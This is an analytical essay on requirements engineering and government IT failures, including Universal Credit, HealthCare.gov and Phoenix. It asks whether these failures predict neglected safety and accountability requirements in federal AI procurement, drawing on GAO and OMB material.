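# What failed government software programmes predict about safety requirements for government AI

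## Requirements, government contracts and what counts as failure

In a government software programme, a public body pays for a computer system to do part of its work, such as paying benefits, collecting taxes or dispatching ambulances. Many large programmes have run late or over budget. Some were cancelled, and others went into service and harmed members of the public. Auditors and engineers often attribute these failures to building or buying a system before anyone had settled what it had to do.

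Governments now buy a lot of artificial intelligence. US federal agencies more than doubled their use of AI between 2023 and 2024, according to *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), a review by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress. If the usual explanation for failed government software programmes is right, the same governments may also neglect to settle what an AI system must not do to people and who is responsible when it does. Whether the record of those programmes supports this prediction depends on what "requirement" and "failure" mean.

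### Requirements, specifications and assumptions

The standard vocabulary for requirements comes from "Four Dark Corners of Requirements Engineering", a 1997 paper by the computer scientists Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson. The paper distinguishes the machine, which is the computer system, from its environment, which is the part of the world the project concerns. In a benefits office, the environment includes claimants, caseworkers, employers and bank accounts. Zave describes the environment as "the only thing" that matters for requirements. A requirement is a statement about people and events outside the computer.

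The University of Waterloo's *Terminology*, a course glossary taken from the 1997 paper, gives short definitions. A domain assumption describes the environment as it is, regardless of what the machine does. A requirement describes the environment as the customer wants the machine to make it. A specification also describes something the customer wants, but it covers only events in which the machine takes part, because programmers must be able to implement it directly. For example, a computer can receive an earnings report or send a payment instruction, but it cannot detect that a claimant has lost a job unless somebody enters that fact.

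The three fit together in one line, which Godfrey, Berry and Trefler (2023), in *A reference model for requirements engineering*, call the Zave–Jackson Validation Formula:

K, S ⊢ R

Engineers have finished the job when they can show that K, S ⊢ R, which means that the domain assumptions (K) and the specification (S) together logically guarantee the requirement (R).

Suppose that a benefits office pays a supplement to households on low incomes, and that its documents contain these statements:

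- Requirement: no household whose income averages less than $1,600 a month loses the supplement.
- Specification: if the earnings reported for a household in a calendar month exceed $1,600, the system stops the next payment; otherwise it pays.
- Assumption: the earnings reported in a calendar month equal the household's average monthly income.

If the assumption holds, the software never stops payments to a household below the limit. But consider a cleaner who earns $700 every two weeks. Her 26 paydays bring in $18,200 a year, or about $1,517 a month, so she qualifies. In ten months of the year she has two paydays and her employer reports $1,400. In the other two she has three, so her employer reports $2,100 and the software stops her supplement. The programmers made no mistake, and a test that enters $2,100 and expects a stopped payment will pass. The requirement still fails twice a year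 for every household paid this way, because the assumption was false.

The office could change the specification so that the system averages earnings over several pay periods, or it could make the assumption true by requiring employers to report monthly equivalents. Either fix depends on someone noticing the problem. Caseworkers and claimants are the most likely to notice it, but they seldom write software contracts. Elicitation means finding out from them, and from lawyers and operators, what the requirements are, and it also brings out assumptions. *Domain Knowledge in Requirements Engineering*, a 2025 review of research on the subject, reports that checking requirements for completeness and feasibility depends heavily on knowledge of the setting.

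Requirements elicitation often goes badly in private industry too. For *Naming the Pain in Requirements Engineering* (2016), Méndez Fernández, Wagner and colleagues surveyed 228 companies in ten countries about 21 known problems. They single out incomplete or hidden requirements as a main one. The causes that Austrian and Brazilian respondents named most often included poorly qualified staff, inexperience and missing domain knowledge. These are practitioners' opinions about their own projects, so they may differ from the actual causes.

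### Kinds of requirement, and how they go wrong

A functional requirement specifies what the system must do, such as pay the supplement to eligible households on the first of the month. A quality requirement specifies how well it must do it, for instance that 99.9 per cent of payments arrive within a day of the due date. A safety requirement specifies that a named harm to people must not occur, or must not exceed a given rate. For the benefits office, it might be that the system wrongly stops payment to no more than one eligible household in 10,000 in a year. An accountability requirement specifies that people can examine and correct a decision. For example, a claimant who loses the supplement can find out which earnings figure caused it, a responsible official can reconstruct the decision, and someone can reverse it if it was wrong.

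These kinds of requirement overlap. A ten-second delay is a quality problem in a tax archive but a safety problem in an ambulance control room. Safety and accountability requirements, though, both mostly protect people who are not parties to the contract. Staff complain about a slow screen on the first morning, but people affected by a computer's decision may not know that a computer made it, let alone why.

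Before paying, a buyer normally runs an acceptance test, an agreed check that the delivered system must pass. The test can check whether the system meets the specification, by feeding in figures and comparing outputs, or whether it meets the requirement, by following real households through a trial and counting how many lose money they were owed. The benefits system above fails the second kind of test even though it passes the first.

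When an audit blames "poor requirements" for a failure, it may mean any of four defects, and they call for different repairs.

| Defect | In the benefits office | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Missing | No document mentions wrongly stopped payments | Elicitation |
| Vague | "The system shall treat claimants fairly" | A measure and a threshold |
| Contradictory | "Pay every claim within five days" and "pay nothing until the employer confirms earnings", where employers take ten | A decision about which comes first |
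| Written but never tested | The contract contains the one-in-10,000 limit, but nobody compares stopped payments with true incomes | A test of the requirement |

Only missing or vague requirements count as under-specified, meaning that a harmful system could still pass as compliant. When two requirements contradict each other, no system can meet both, so the supplier chooses which one to break. An untested requirement may be well written. A government that specified every requirement but never tested systems against them would still hurt people, and better drafting would not prevent that.

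### High-impact AI

The US government has a formal category, "high-impact" AI, for systems whose failures matter most to the public. The White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which issues rules to federal agencies, defined it in *Memo 25-21* (April 2025). AI is high-impact when its output is a "principal basis" for decisions or actions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on any of the following: civil rights, liberties or privacy; access to education, housing, credit, employment and similar programmes; access to critical government services; human health and safety; critical infrastructure or public safety; and strategic assets. OMB presumes that certain uses qualify, including decisions about benefit claims, continued eligibility and suspected benefit fraud.

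The cleaner's case falls outside the high-impact category because OMB's definition of AI excludes systems that only follow rules written by people, such as the crude monthly threshold that cut her off. A learned model that predicted her income would be presumed high-impact.

Whether a use of AI counts as high-impact also depends on how officials use the output. In *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process*, Kupor (2026) gave the view of the Office of Personnel Management, the federal personnel agency he directs, that an AI output is generally not a principal basis for a decision if an official independently reviews the underlying record and the justification for the decision comes from that review. If officials merely ratify the output, the agency considers the use high-impact despite the nominal review. In Zave and Jackson's terms, the label rests on a domain assumption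 about how busy officials behave, so it can become wrong even if the software does not change.

For high-impact uses of AI, OMB requires agencies, at a minimum, to test before deployment, complete an impact assessment, monitor the system in use, train its operators, keep suitable human oversight, offer timely human review and appeal where appropriate, and take feedback. Most of these duties fall on the agency. OMB sets no maximum error rate, so the agency has to decide what result counts as a pass and, if it needs the vendor's help, put that into the contract. Agencies' chief AI officers may waive individual requirements in writing, and small, time-limited pilots are exempt if they meet certain conditions.

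### From solicitation to delivery

GAO divides federal purchasing into pre-award, award and post-award phases. In the pre-award phase, officials plan the purchase, research the market, define the requirements and write the solicitation, the document that invites offers. Adding a missing requirement at this point takes little more than writing another paragraph. OMB's companion memo on buying AI, M-25-22, directs agencies to assemble a team with legal, privacy and civil-rights expertise, and to determine early whether the use is likely to be high-impact, so that bidders know what documentation they will have to provide.

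Agencies sometimes skip defining requirements to save time. The Department of Defense's Maven programme analyses imagery to identify potential targets. The department wanted this capability quickly, so it first funded Maven without well-defined or documented requirements. Officials told GAO that they then could not hold vendors accountable for weekly deliverables. They have been adding metrics and model performance requirements ahead of follow-on contracts.

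At award, officials evaluate the offers, negotiate and choose a supplier. A contracting officer, who has legal authority to bind the government, then signs the contract. The supplier owes only what the contract contains, so needs left out of it are not binding. OMB encourages agencies to test AI products before signing.

After awarding a contract, the agency oversees the work, tests what the supplier delivers and decides whether to accept it. Under long-standing federal contract clauses, the government may still order changes within the general scope of a custom contract, but it must compensate the supplier for the extra work. Changing a commercial contract requires both sides to agree. The Federal Emergency Management Agency faced this limit when it bought a generative AI tool to help communities draft disaster-mitigation plans. To meet its deadlines, it ordered through an existing contract,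 which restricted the AI terms it could include, and officials told GAO that they could not require the vendor to carry out testing after award. In another case, the General Services Administration, the government's central purchasing agency, bought software for tracking building maintenance, and the vendor added a chatbot that the agency had not asked for.

A second signature is required on OMB's impact assessment, from the person who accepts the risk of a high-impact use. The assessment is due by deployment, which can come long after award. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS), a policy research group, has found that agencies and vendors struggle to tell at what stage of a purchase such assessments belong. If an assessor finds the fortnightly-pay problem before award, the agency can cover it in the solicitation, but after award the agency has to change a signed contract and find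 the money for the change.

### Who pays for a bad requirement

Under a firm-fixed-price contract, the supplier delivers for an agreed sum and pays for any overrun. Under a cost-reimbursement contract, the government pays the supplier's allowable costs, within limits. Federal rules tie the choice to how well the requirements are defined. Fixed prices suit work with what GAO calls "reasonably definite requirements", while cost reimbursement is allowed when the work is too poorly defined for anyone to estimate its price accurately.

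The contract type affects how under-specification shows up. Under a cost-reimbursement contract, the parties can discover a missing requirement halfway through and build it, and the overrun appears in the budget. Under a fixed-price contract, a supplier has an incentive to adopt the cheapest reading of a vague clause, so the budget looks healthy but users get software that lacks something they need. Federal practice is moving towards fixed prices. Crowder (2026), in *How Fixed-Price Contracts Are Raising the Stakes for GovCon*, calls fixed price the new federal default and warns contractors about the cost risk they are taking on. Crowder writes in the trade press for a firm that sells to those contractors, so "default" may be a little strong.

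Buyers also choose between custom and commercial software. For a custom system, the government states its requirements and the supplier derives a specification from them. A commercial product comes with a specification that its maker wrote for the general market, so the buyer has to check whether that specification, given the facts of its own office, yields the result it needs. The buyer still needs to state its requirements, but this step is easier to skip because the purchase can go through without anyone writing them down.

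The federal government has been pushing agencies to buy commercial products since executive orders in March and April 2025. The Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the main federal rulebook for purchasing, is also being revised. By September 2026 the FAR Council had begun eight of the 12 rulemakings that will replace the whole text, including one that trims the requirements for commercial purchases, according to the law firm Wiley's *FAR Council Issues Second Round of FAR Overhaul Proposed Rules*. Nearly all agencies already use interim versions.

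Most of the AI contracts that GAO examined were for services. Under such a contract, the vendor supplies outputs continuously and may update the model, so an acceptance test at delivery covers only the version delivered.

### Four meanings of failure

A programme can fail by going over budget, by finishing late, by being abandoned, or by going into service and doing harm. The term "failed IT projects" covers all of these, but a programme can fail in one way and succeed in another. The benefits system in the example could arrive on time and under budget and still cut off thousands of eligible households. Abandoning a project can also be good management, even though a count of cancelled projects would treat it as a failure. The Department of Veterans Affairs paid for a custom AI system, SoKat, to look for signs of suicidal thinking in veterans' survey responses. It retired SoKat in January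 2023, before the system entered production, because it did not improve on existing tools enough to justify the extra cost.

Overspending, delay and cancellation are also far easier to count than harm to the public. The buyer has records of the budget, the schedule and any decision to cancel, and a researcher can compare hundreds of projects on the same scale, for example by classing those that overran their budgets by more than 25 per cent as cost outliers. Harm to the public is discovered through complaints, court cases and inquiries, often years after the project's accounts have closed, and nobody knows how many cases are never discovered.

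The measures can conflict. If a department learns late that its system must handle fortnightly pay, and spends six months and several million dollars fixing it, the project is recorded as late and over budget, even though the fix protects claimants. Shipping on schedule without the fix would harm them, but no failure would be recorded until someone sued.

The record of failed government software programmes mostly measures overspending, delay and cancellation. The question is whether it also predicts that governments will deploy AI systems that harm people because nobody wrote down the safety or accountability requirement that would have prevented the harm. For the prediction to hold, poor requirements must have caused a good share of the old failures, and the same weakness must extend to requirements that protect outsiders. It must also be possible to write such requirements for AI in a form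 that someone can test, since otherwise careless purchasing isn't the underlying problem. Finally, the clauses and rules that governments have added since must have failed to fix the weakness.

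## How three large programmes lost track of what they had to do

Universal Credit in Britain, HealthCare.gov in the United States and the Phoenix pay system in Canada went badly at launch, and auditors traced much of the trouble to confusion about what the systems had to do. British officials started building a benefits system before the government had settled its rules. In the US, dozens of companies worked on an insurance website with nobody clearly in charge of the whole project. Canadian officials launched their payroll system knowing that it lacked necessary functions, because they wanted to stay within budget and on schedule.

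### Universal Credit

In November 2010 the UK government announced Universal Credit, a single monthly payment to replace six means-tested benefits for working-age people. It wanted a simpler system in which any amount of work would leave people better off. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which owned the programme, promised to take the first claims in October 2013 and to move all eight million households by October 2017. According to *From disaster to completion* (Timmins, 2026), a history of the programme for the Institute for Government, the government's policy paper called the software a development "of moderate scale". The software eventually grew to more than four million lines of code.

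DWP normally settled a policy before building the software. It estimated that this method could not deliver Universal Credit before April 2015, so it turned to "agile" development, in which programmers build in small steps and work out the requirements with users as they go. *Universal Credit* (2013), a report by the National Audit Office, which audits public spending for Parliament, shows that design and building began in January 2011. DWP laid the detailed regulations before Parliament in December 2012, four months before the pilot was due to start. The department could not explain to the auditors how it had chosen October 2013 for the national rollout. Iain Duncan Smith, the minister in charge, says that civil servants gave him the timetable, while civil servants say that it was political. An adviser to Duncan Smith told Timmins that the programme had to start before the next election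 so that a new government could not reverse it.

The National Audit Office concluded that many of Universal Credit's problems came from the lack of a detailed view of how it was meant to work. Policy staff in London were still aligning the rules of six benefits while up to 1,000 people developed the software, mostly elsewhere. In June 2012 the government's information-security authority, CESG, reported that DWP had not agreed a clear, documented scope of work with each supplier. This made it harder to hold suppliers to account and caused confusion about how their systems would interact.

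Early in 2011 DWP decided that claimants should do as much as possible online, including changing their bank details. This required much stronger protection against fraud, but by mid-2012 the department still could not agree what protection it needed. In October the Cabinet Office rejected its £55 million proposal for hardware and networks as needlessly elaborate, and DWP instead used a £2 million version that could support only the pilot. By January 2013 it had a long-term security design, but the design was so complex that it would have conflicted with the aim of getting claimants online. Nobody had decided which of the two requirements took priority.

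The Major Projects Authority, a Cabinet Office unit that checked large projects, pointed out the lack of a worked-out design in November 2011 and again in May 2012. By January 2013 DWP had not fully carried out two-thirds of the recommendations that the unit and DWP's own auditors had made in 2012. That month a review team visited the programmers in Warrington. Its leader told Timmins that some staff burst into tears, relieved that they could finally tell someone what was happening. In February the government stopped the programme and "reset" it.

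The pilot went ahead in April 2013 at one site instead of four. It accepted only single, childless jobseekers with simple circumstances, and staff calculated their income by hand. DWP had spent £303 million on IT by then. It first wrote off £34 million of this, and by late 2014 it had written off or marked down about £130 million of software. While it built a new system, it kept the old one running as an interim version, which cost £837 million, according to the National Audit Office's *Rolling out Universal Credit* (2018).

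The problems affected claimants too. In 2017 DWP paid about 113,000 new claims, a quarter of the total, an average of four weeks late. Local authorities and landlords reported rising rent arrears. In DWP's own survey, four in ten claimants on the new system were in financial difficulty, although Timmins points out that the auditors gave no comparison with people on the old benefits. DWP denied that Universal Credit caused hardship, saying that claimants could ask for an advance.

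Some of this hardship came from requirements that ministers chose deliberately. They wanted benefits to resemble a monthly salary, so claimants waited a month for an assessment and another week for the payment. Until 2018 claimants waited a further week because the Treasury wanted to save money. DWP also assesses earnings by the month, as in the cleaner's example, even though many claimants are paid weekly or fortnightly. A fuller specification would have produced the same wait more reliably. To prevent the harm, someone would have had to find out beforehand how people without savings would pay their rent during the wait, and ministers would have had to act on the answer.

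DWP also made false assumptions about claimants. It expected 90 per cent of them to be able to prove their identity online, but only 38 per cent could, so staff had to do the checks. When it began moving people off the old benefits, it assumed that 3 per cent of households would fail to apply for Universal Credit after receiving a letter. By December 2023 the figure for closed cases was 21 per cent, according to the National Audit Office's *Progress in implementing Universal Credit* (2024). Interviews with 30 claimants suggested that some thought the letter did not apply to them, or that DWP would move them automatically. The small number of complaints reassured the department, but it reassured the auditors less, because it did not show that people were getting what they were owed. By the end of March 2026, 360,030 people had not applied and had lost their old benefits, according to the Department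 for Work and Pensions' *Completing the move to Universal Credit* (2026). That total includes both people who no longer qualified or no longer wanted the money and people who misunderstood the letter.

The recovery suggests that unsettled policy alone did not ruin the first system. DWP built the replacement in-house, with engineers working alongside policy, operations and security staff. They began in November 2014 with 24 claimants in one part of south London, while more than 100 people watched for errors, and took until February 2016 to accept every type of new claim across that borough. *Universal Credit* (2014), the National Audit Office's follow-up, found that DWP still lacked detailed plans for its systems and processes. Ministers kept changing the policy throughout, but the new system coped. In the first three months of the pandemic DWP received 2.4 million new claims, and the website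 slowed at times but did not crash. The Cabinet Office believed that DWP had never properly used agile methods before the reset. On that view, a programme could survive starting before the rules were final, provided that the people writing the rules kept talking to the engineers.

DWP has almost finished replacing six old benefits with Universal Credit. It closed two of the last ones on 31 March 2026, when more than eight million people were claiming Universal Credit, according to its statement to Parliament, *Abolition of Legacy Benefits* (2026). The last, for people with illnesses and disabilities, ended on 1 July, except for claimants who need someone else to manage their claim (Osborne, *Income-related ESA*, 2026). The programme is nearly nine years late, but the early confusion caused only some of the delay. In 2016 ministers postponed completion because new limits on benefits required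 large software rewrites. The pandemic then halted development, and in 2022 the government put off moving sick and disabled claimants until 2028 to save about £1 billion, a decision it later reversed.

The cost is similarly hard to attribute. DWP's original figure was £2.2 billion and its December 2023 estimate was £2.9 billion. The National Audit Office says the rise since 2018 came mainly from inflation, new anti-fraud measures and the longer timetable.

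DWP also cannot show that it met some of its own goals. In *Progress in implementing Universal Credit*, the UK Parliament's Public Accounts Committee found that DWP could not measure the large savings it had promised from reduced fraud and error.

### HealthCare.gov

The Affordable Care Act of 2010 let Americans compare and buy health insurance through new online marketplaces, often with a subsidy. States could build their own marketplace or use the federal one, HealthCare.gov, which 36 states used when it opened on 1 October 2013. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), part of the Department of Health and Human Services, was responsible for HealthCare.gov. For each application, the site had to check the person's identity, citizenship and income against records held by several other agencies, calculate a subsidy, display insurers' plans and send the chosen insurer an enrolment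 record.

CMS ordered the two main components in September 2011, before it knew how many states would use the site or what many of the rules would be. CGI Federal was to build the marketplace, and QSSI was to build the data hub that connected it to other agencies' records. Because the work was loosely defined, CMS used cost-reimbursement contracts. The department's inspector general later counted 60 contracts with 33 companies. CMS kept the job of fitting the pieces together but split responsibility for policy, technology and contracting among separate offices.

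GAO traced the effect on costs in its July 2014 audit, *HealthCare.gov*. Between September 2011 and February 2014, the amount committed rose from $56 million to more than $209 million for the marketplace order, and from $30 million to nearly $85 million for the data hub. GAO attributed the growth mainly to new and changing requirements, made worse by gaps in oversight. Nobody had made clear who could give contractors instructions, and CMS staff who had no authority to commit money told them to do extra work worth about $30 million.

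The neglected requirement was that an ordinary person could get from the front page to a completed enrolment while many others tried to do the same. Each company could finish its own part without guaranteeing this. CMS postponed a key review of the system's readiness from March to September 2013, which left only weeks to fix any problems before launch. It also put off a feature that would have let visitors browse plans without an account, so everyone had to register first. Registration failed under the load within hours, and six people enrolled on the first day.

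CMS had received warnings about the project for two years. In a February 2016 case study, the inspector general identified the lack of clear leadership as the most important cause of the project's failure. The lack of leadership delayed decisions, left staff unsure who was responsible for which tasks, and kept managers from seeing how bad the situation had become.

Most of the harm fell on people who needed cover from January 2014 and spent weeks unable to apply. Some of them were losing existing policies. Insurers also received faulty enrolment records. The government then put one official in charge of the repair, brought in outside engineers and made QSSI responsible for coordinating the other contractors. By early December most visitors could use the site. CMS replaced CGI Federal with Accenture in January 2014, under a contract that grew from $91 million to $175 million by June. About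 5.4 million people chose a plan through the federal site in the first enrolment period, and about 30 states still relied on it for 2026 cover.

The speed of the repair is evidence that divided ownership caused much of the failure, since the law did not change in those two months and the engineers kept most of the code. But they also had more money and the president's attention, so better coordination does not fully explain the repair.

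### Phoenix

In 2009, Canada's federal government began replacing its decades-old payroll system. It wanted one system, Phoenix, to pay about 290,000 employees in 101 departments and agencies. It also planned to replace about 1,200 pay advisers in 46 departments with fewer than half as many at a new centre in Miramichi, New Brunswick. It expected to save C$70 million a year. The department now called Public Services and Procurement Canada owned the project and hired IBM to design and build the software.

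According to the Auditor General of Canada's *Building and Implementing the Phoenix Pay System* (2018), the government had approved $155 million for the software, but IBM estimated in 2012 that it would cost $274 million. The executives in charge of Phoenix removed some functions, postponed others, cut staff and compressed the schedule rather than ask for more money or time.

One of the missing functions was processing requests for retroactive pay, which employers owe when, for example, a union agreement raises wages from a past date. This was routine work in a workforce covered by dozens of such agreements. The executives knew the function was missing and launched Phoenix without it. They also cancelled a one-department pilot that could have exposed the problems, and they never tested the system as a whole. Phoenix went live in two stages in February and April 2016. The Auditor General called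 the project "an incomprehensible failure of project management and oversight".

Officials had also overlooked much of what local pay advisers did. Federal pay followed more than 80,000 rules, and the advisers dealt with exceptions and late paperwork that the formal procedures did not cover. Phoenix worked properly only if managers entered every promotion, leave period or temporary assignment on time, and many did not. The specification therefore depended on a domain assumption about managers' habits, and the advisers best placed to correct it were losing their jobs.

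By June 2017 the government owed $228 million to 51,000 employees it had underpaid, while 59,000 others owed it $295 million in overpayments. Some employees had gone months without proper pay. A Senate committee warned in 2018 that the unplanned costs could reach $2.2 billion by 2023, many times the expected savings. The government hired more pay staff, compensated employees and started looking for a replacement. In 2025 it chose a commercial product, Dayforce, but it has kept using Phoenix to pay federal employees in the meantime.

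Better requirements gathering would have fixed only part of this. Consulting the pay advisers would have revealed the late paperwork, but the executives already knew about the requirement for retroactive pay. They dropped it, and no one independent of the project could stop them.

### The three mechanisms

Each programme illustrates a mechanism that could operate elsewhere. A mechanism is useful for prediction only if it is specific enough that an investigator could examine a failed programme and find the mechanism absent.

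| Mechanism | How it leads to failure | What would show it was absent |
|---|---|---|
| Policy change | The government sets a launch date before it settles the rules. Programmers build on provisional rules, which then change. Nobody works out which code and tests each change affects. Rework uses up the time for testing, and the system launches incomplete or wrong. | The rules were stable before design began, or records link each change to revised code and a passed test. |
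| Divided ownership | Several offices and suppliers each take one part of a service. Each meets its own specification. Requirements that depend on all the parts belong to nobody, and problems appear only when the parts first run together. Nobody has both the knowledge and the authority to delay the launch. | One named person controlled the overall requirement and the launch decision, and the whole service passed a realistic test beforehand. |
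| Elicitation gap | Managers fix a budget and a date, then cut consultation and trials to meet them. What front-line staff know never reaches the specification, or known needs fall off the list. Tests cover only what is left, and users discover the omission. | Staff and affected people reviewed the requirements, and a trial on real cases found nothing important missing. |

The mechanisms overlap. CMS had unsettled rules as well as divided ownership, and Universal Credit had four main suppliers and five successive senior officials in charge between mid-2012 and May 2013. An investigator who finds one mechanism therefore has to check for the others before deciding what would have prevented the failure.

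Policy changes and the elicitation gap also differ in how directly they cause harm. Policy changes delayed Universal Credit for years after the reset, but a delay leaves people on the old system, which still pays them. Claimants are at greater risk when the rules change but the launch date does not. The elicitation gap is more dangerous, because a programme can keep to its schedule while missing something that people depend on.

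A sceptic could argue that deadlines caused the problems with requirements in all three cases. DWP, CMS and the Phoenix team each worked towards a date that left too little time, and each kept going after warnings. The National Audit Office advised DWP not to let arbitrary time pressure drive decisions or excuse missing information. It also criticised the department's weak control of suppliers and a "good news" culture that discouraged staff from raising problems. If deadlines and poor management are the deeper causes, teaching officials to write better requirements will achieve little, because the next rushed team will drop them. Phoenix supports this argument most strongly. Universal Credit supports it less, because the early programme had no agreed design, and a later deadline would not by itself have produced one.

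### Do other audits find the same things?

The Canadian government had studied why such projects fail before it launched Phoenix. The audit office of Shared Services Canada, the agency that runs federal computing infrastructure, reviewed 19 reports on large public IT projects in 11 jurisdictions across five countries. The projects were worth about $19 billion in total, and the newest source in the review dates from September 2012. The review, *What prevents large IT projects from being successful?*, concluded that projects rarely fail because of the technology. It attributed the failures to governance, project management and a poor understanding of the people the system was for.

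Divided ownership contributed to problems in Ontario and Oregon. Auditors of Ontario's electronic health records found that no central authority was giving direction, so accountability was unclear and the project grew well beyond its original scope. In Oregon, a data-centre project missed some of its objectives partly because it had no dedicated management structure.

Three large programmes also provide good evidence of the elicitation gap. Western Australia tried to centralise finance, purchasing and personnel work for its agencies without first agreeing with them what service they would get. In a sample of agencies that had joined, 91 per cent said service had got worse, and the state closed the programme after seven years and $401 million. The US Department of Veterans Affairs spent an estimated $127 million over nine years on an appointment-scheduling system without getting any of the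 planned capabilities. Auditors listed incomplete requirements among the causes, along with running tests at the same time that should have been run in sequence. Canada's national health-records project aimed to make every patient's records available to authorised professionals, but 80 per cent of visits to doctors took place outside institutions such as hospitals, and few doctors used computerised systems in their offices.

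The Government of Canada review does not identify shifting law or policy as a major theme, though it describes plans that changed and projects that risked becoming obsolete before they were finished. Many of its cases were data centres and back-office services, whose requirements depend less on legislation than a benefits system's do. Changes in law or policy may therefore matter mainly for software that carries out a new law.

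The 19 reports are weaker evidence than 19 separate government cases would be, because at least two concern the same US department and one is a magazine article about private companies. The review also groups the findings under management headings, so a missing requirement may appear as poor planning in one case and as weak client service in another. Learning these lessons may not be enough to prevent failure. According to the review, DWP had responded to earlier criticism by setting up a governance framework that all its projects had to follow, but it then lost control of Universal Credit.

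*Adapting for Inertia* grew out of a former New South Wales official's doctoral research at the Australian National University into why the same problems keep returning. Its opening chapter, *Governance doesn't seem to be working too well*, describes an unnamed state software project that had to produce a business case and pass an independent review. The reviewers congratulated the team, and the government approved the money. People began challenging the business case as soon as work started, and by the end it bore no relation to what the team was doing. The government kept approving the project to continue, but it finished far over time and budget.

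The study reports whether people who work on and oversee large projects in Australia and New Zealand think the rules help. It deliberately avoided scoring projects by time and cost, so it can show how insiders explain failure but not how often each cause occurs. But it does cast doubt on whether governments check that their remedies work. A 2008 review of the Australian government's technology recommended reforms, and when a parliamentary committee asked in 2017 what had happened to them, it learned that agencies did not collect that information.

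These three failures don't show how common the mechanisms are among government software programmes generally, because auditors tend to examine projects that are very large or already in trouble, and researchers then study the audits. Successful programmes may also have had changing rules, several owners and hurried consultation. DWP itself merged its unemployment and benefit offices in the 2000s on budget and roughly on time, and Timmins reports that the software for a later sickness benefit worked well. A fair test would compare those programmes with Universal Credit to see whether their officials had settled the requirements earlier or had simply given themselves enough time.

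## The view that AI purchases will repeat the old failures

One view is that governments will buy AI much as they have bought other software. Most of the departments that mishandled benefits, insurance and payroll systems still exist, and they still buy technology in much the same way. On this view, they will again sign contracts before settling what they need, and they will neglect safety and accountability most of all. The technology-market analyst firm TechMarketView similarly judged in *Government AI response* (2025) that the UK government's latest promises about AI showed how little had changed in its approach to digital projects.

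### The argument step by step

The argument's first premise is that the old programmes failed because of how institutions behaved, not because the technology was too hard. The Canadian review of 19 reports reached that conclusion, and later British audits support it. The National Audit Office's *Government's approach to technology suppliers* (2025) covers five large programmes, including Universal Credit. Together, their delays total at least 29 years and their costs rose by more than £3 billion. In all five, the way departments dealt with suppliers contributed to the problems.

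The auditors also found that departments under pressure to deliver sometimes award contracts before they understand what they need. Officials had a 12-week timetable for the Green Homes Grant, a home-improvement voucher scheme. No bidder thought it could fully build the application system by the launch date, but the department awarded the contract anyway and left some terms to settle afterwards. The full system was still not in place when the scheme closed. A department with this habit could just as easily sign an AI contract too early.

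The next premise is that the same institutions now buy AI using the same procedures. For *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI*, Johnson, Silva and colleagues (2025) interviewed 19 employees in seven US cities and found that the cities buy AI under decades-old rules that also cover pencils and school buses. In Britain, the Public Accounts Committee reported in *Use of AI in Government* (2025) that government purchasing had not adapted to a technology market of subscriptions and fewer, larger suppliers. About half of the digital and data jobs that the civil service advertised in 2024 went unfilled. Some of the institutions buying AI also ran the earlier failed programmes. The US Department of Veterans Affairs, for example, spent nine years on an appointment system without getting what it planned, and now buys AI to help assess veterans' benefit claims.

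The last premise explains why safety and accountability would suffer most. In a large purchase, a finance director defends the budget, a minister or senior executive defends the launch date, and the managers who will use the system defend its features. Often nobody with money or authority is responsible for protecting claimants from being wrongly refused. The department may never learn of the error, and the claimant suffers most of the harm.

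Two findings support this premise indirectly. The National Audit Office found that commercial teams lead most digital purchases but do not run the systems they buy. When engineers ask for requirements that keep a system sound and maintainable, commercial teams sometimes strike them out as "savings". Those requirements concern upkeep more than safety, but both kinds are vulnerable because someone else deals with the consequences of leaving them out. In the US cities, a requirement seems more likely to survive when it is part of somebody's job. Most employees there did not mention privacy or surveillance when they described how they reviewed technology. Those who did worked in a few cities that had made these matters priorities, and cities with privacy programmes often gave their privacy staff AI work too. One privacy specialist asked vendors where their training data came from and whether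 people had consented to its use.

The argument could hold even if poor requirements were not the root cause of the old failures. If deadlines were to blame, rushed teams would drop requirements from AI contracts too. But the argument assumes that institutions have learned little from those failures. The Department for Work and Pensions built a working Universal Credit system after its first attempt collapsed, so an institution can change its methods without being replaced.

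### What the argument predicts

Put this generally, the argument could absorb almost any bad news about government AI. To test it, an investigator needs predictions that purchasing records could contradict. It supports at least these:

- Agencies sign AI contracts that do not state what the system must achieve.
- Contracts contain no duty to test the system once it is in use.
- AI reaches staff or the public although nobody requested or reviewed it.
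- Buyers overlook foreseeable harms and discover which contract terms they needed only after something goes wrong.
- Agencies do not record what they learn from one AI purchase for use in the next.
- A programme that suffered from a missing requirement omits it again in its next contract.
- Contracts omit safety and accountability requirements more often than requirements about price, delivery or security.
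- These omissions harm members of the public.

Vague contracts and forgotten lessons would show only that governments buy AI carelessly. An investigator could show that safety and accountability requirements fare worst only by comparing them with other requirements in the same contracts.

### Contracts without requirements or tests

The most detailed evidence comes from GAO's 2026 review of federal AI purchases. Its auditors examined 13 acquisitions by the Departments of Defense, Homeland Security and Veterans Affairs and the General Services Administration (GSA). They read programme documents and 44 contracts and agreements signed between September 2018 and February 2025, and interviewed the officials involved. They chose acquisitions that varied in contract type, in effect on the public, and in whether the system was custom or commercial. GAO cautions that the results do not generalise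 to other purchases.

Officials at all four agencies and at the Department of Commerce said they had difficulty defining requirements and contract terms. All five also had trouble deciding how to test AI. GAO's auditors picked out problems that most of the agencies had mentioned and then checked them with the rest, which partly explains the unanimity, so the individual cases are more informative.

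Maven, the Defense Department's system for finding potential targets in imagery, is the clearest case of missing requirements. The department put speed first, as the Universal Credit team had before the reset. Maven officials described gaps concerning weekly deliverables and model performance, but did not say whether the contracts also lacked a safety requirement, such as a limit on how often the software may mistake a home for a military building. Maven is therefore evidence that the department under-specified an AI system, but not that it neglected safety in particular.

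The best example of a missing test is the planning tool that officials at the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) bought, knowingly giving up the right to require testing after award. The testing was meant to improve the tool's planning features. The tool only helped to draft documents, so a bad output would have hurt people only if planners had failed to correct it. FEMA has since retired the tool.

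Veterans Affairs' Automated Decision Support system is closer to the benefits office described earlier, because it helps assess veterans' claims. Officials there lacked the technical expertise to set effective criteria for choosing a vendor. They also found that the department's standard security wording was too weak to protect veterans' information, and started drafting stronger terms. The standard wording had under-specified a requirement that protects people outside the contract, but the officials noticed this themselves, and GAO mentions no breach that prompted them.

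GAO does not report how many of the 44 contracts set a maximum error rate, gave people a way to appeal or required the vendor to help explain a decision. Those figures would be the most direct evidence of whether agencies neglect safety and accountability.

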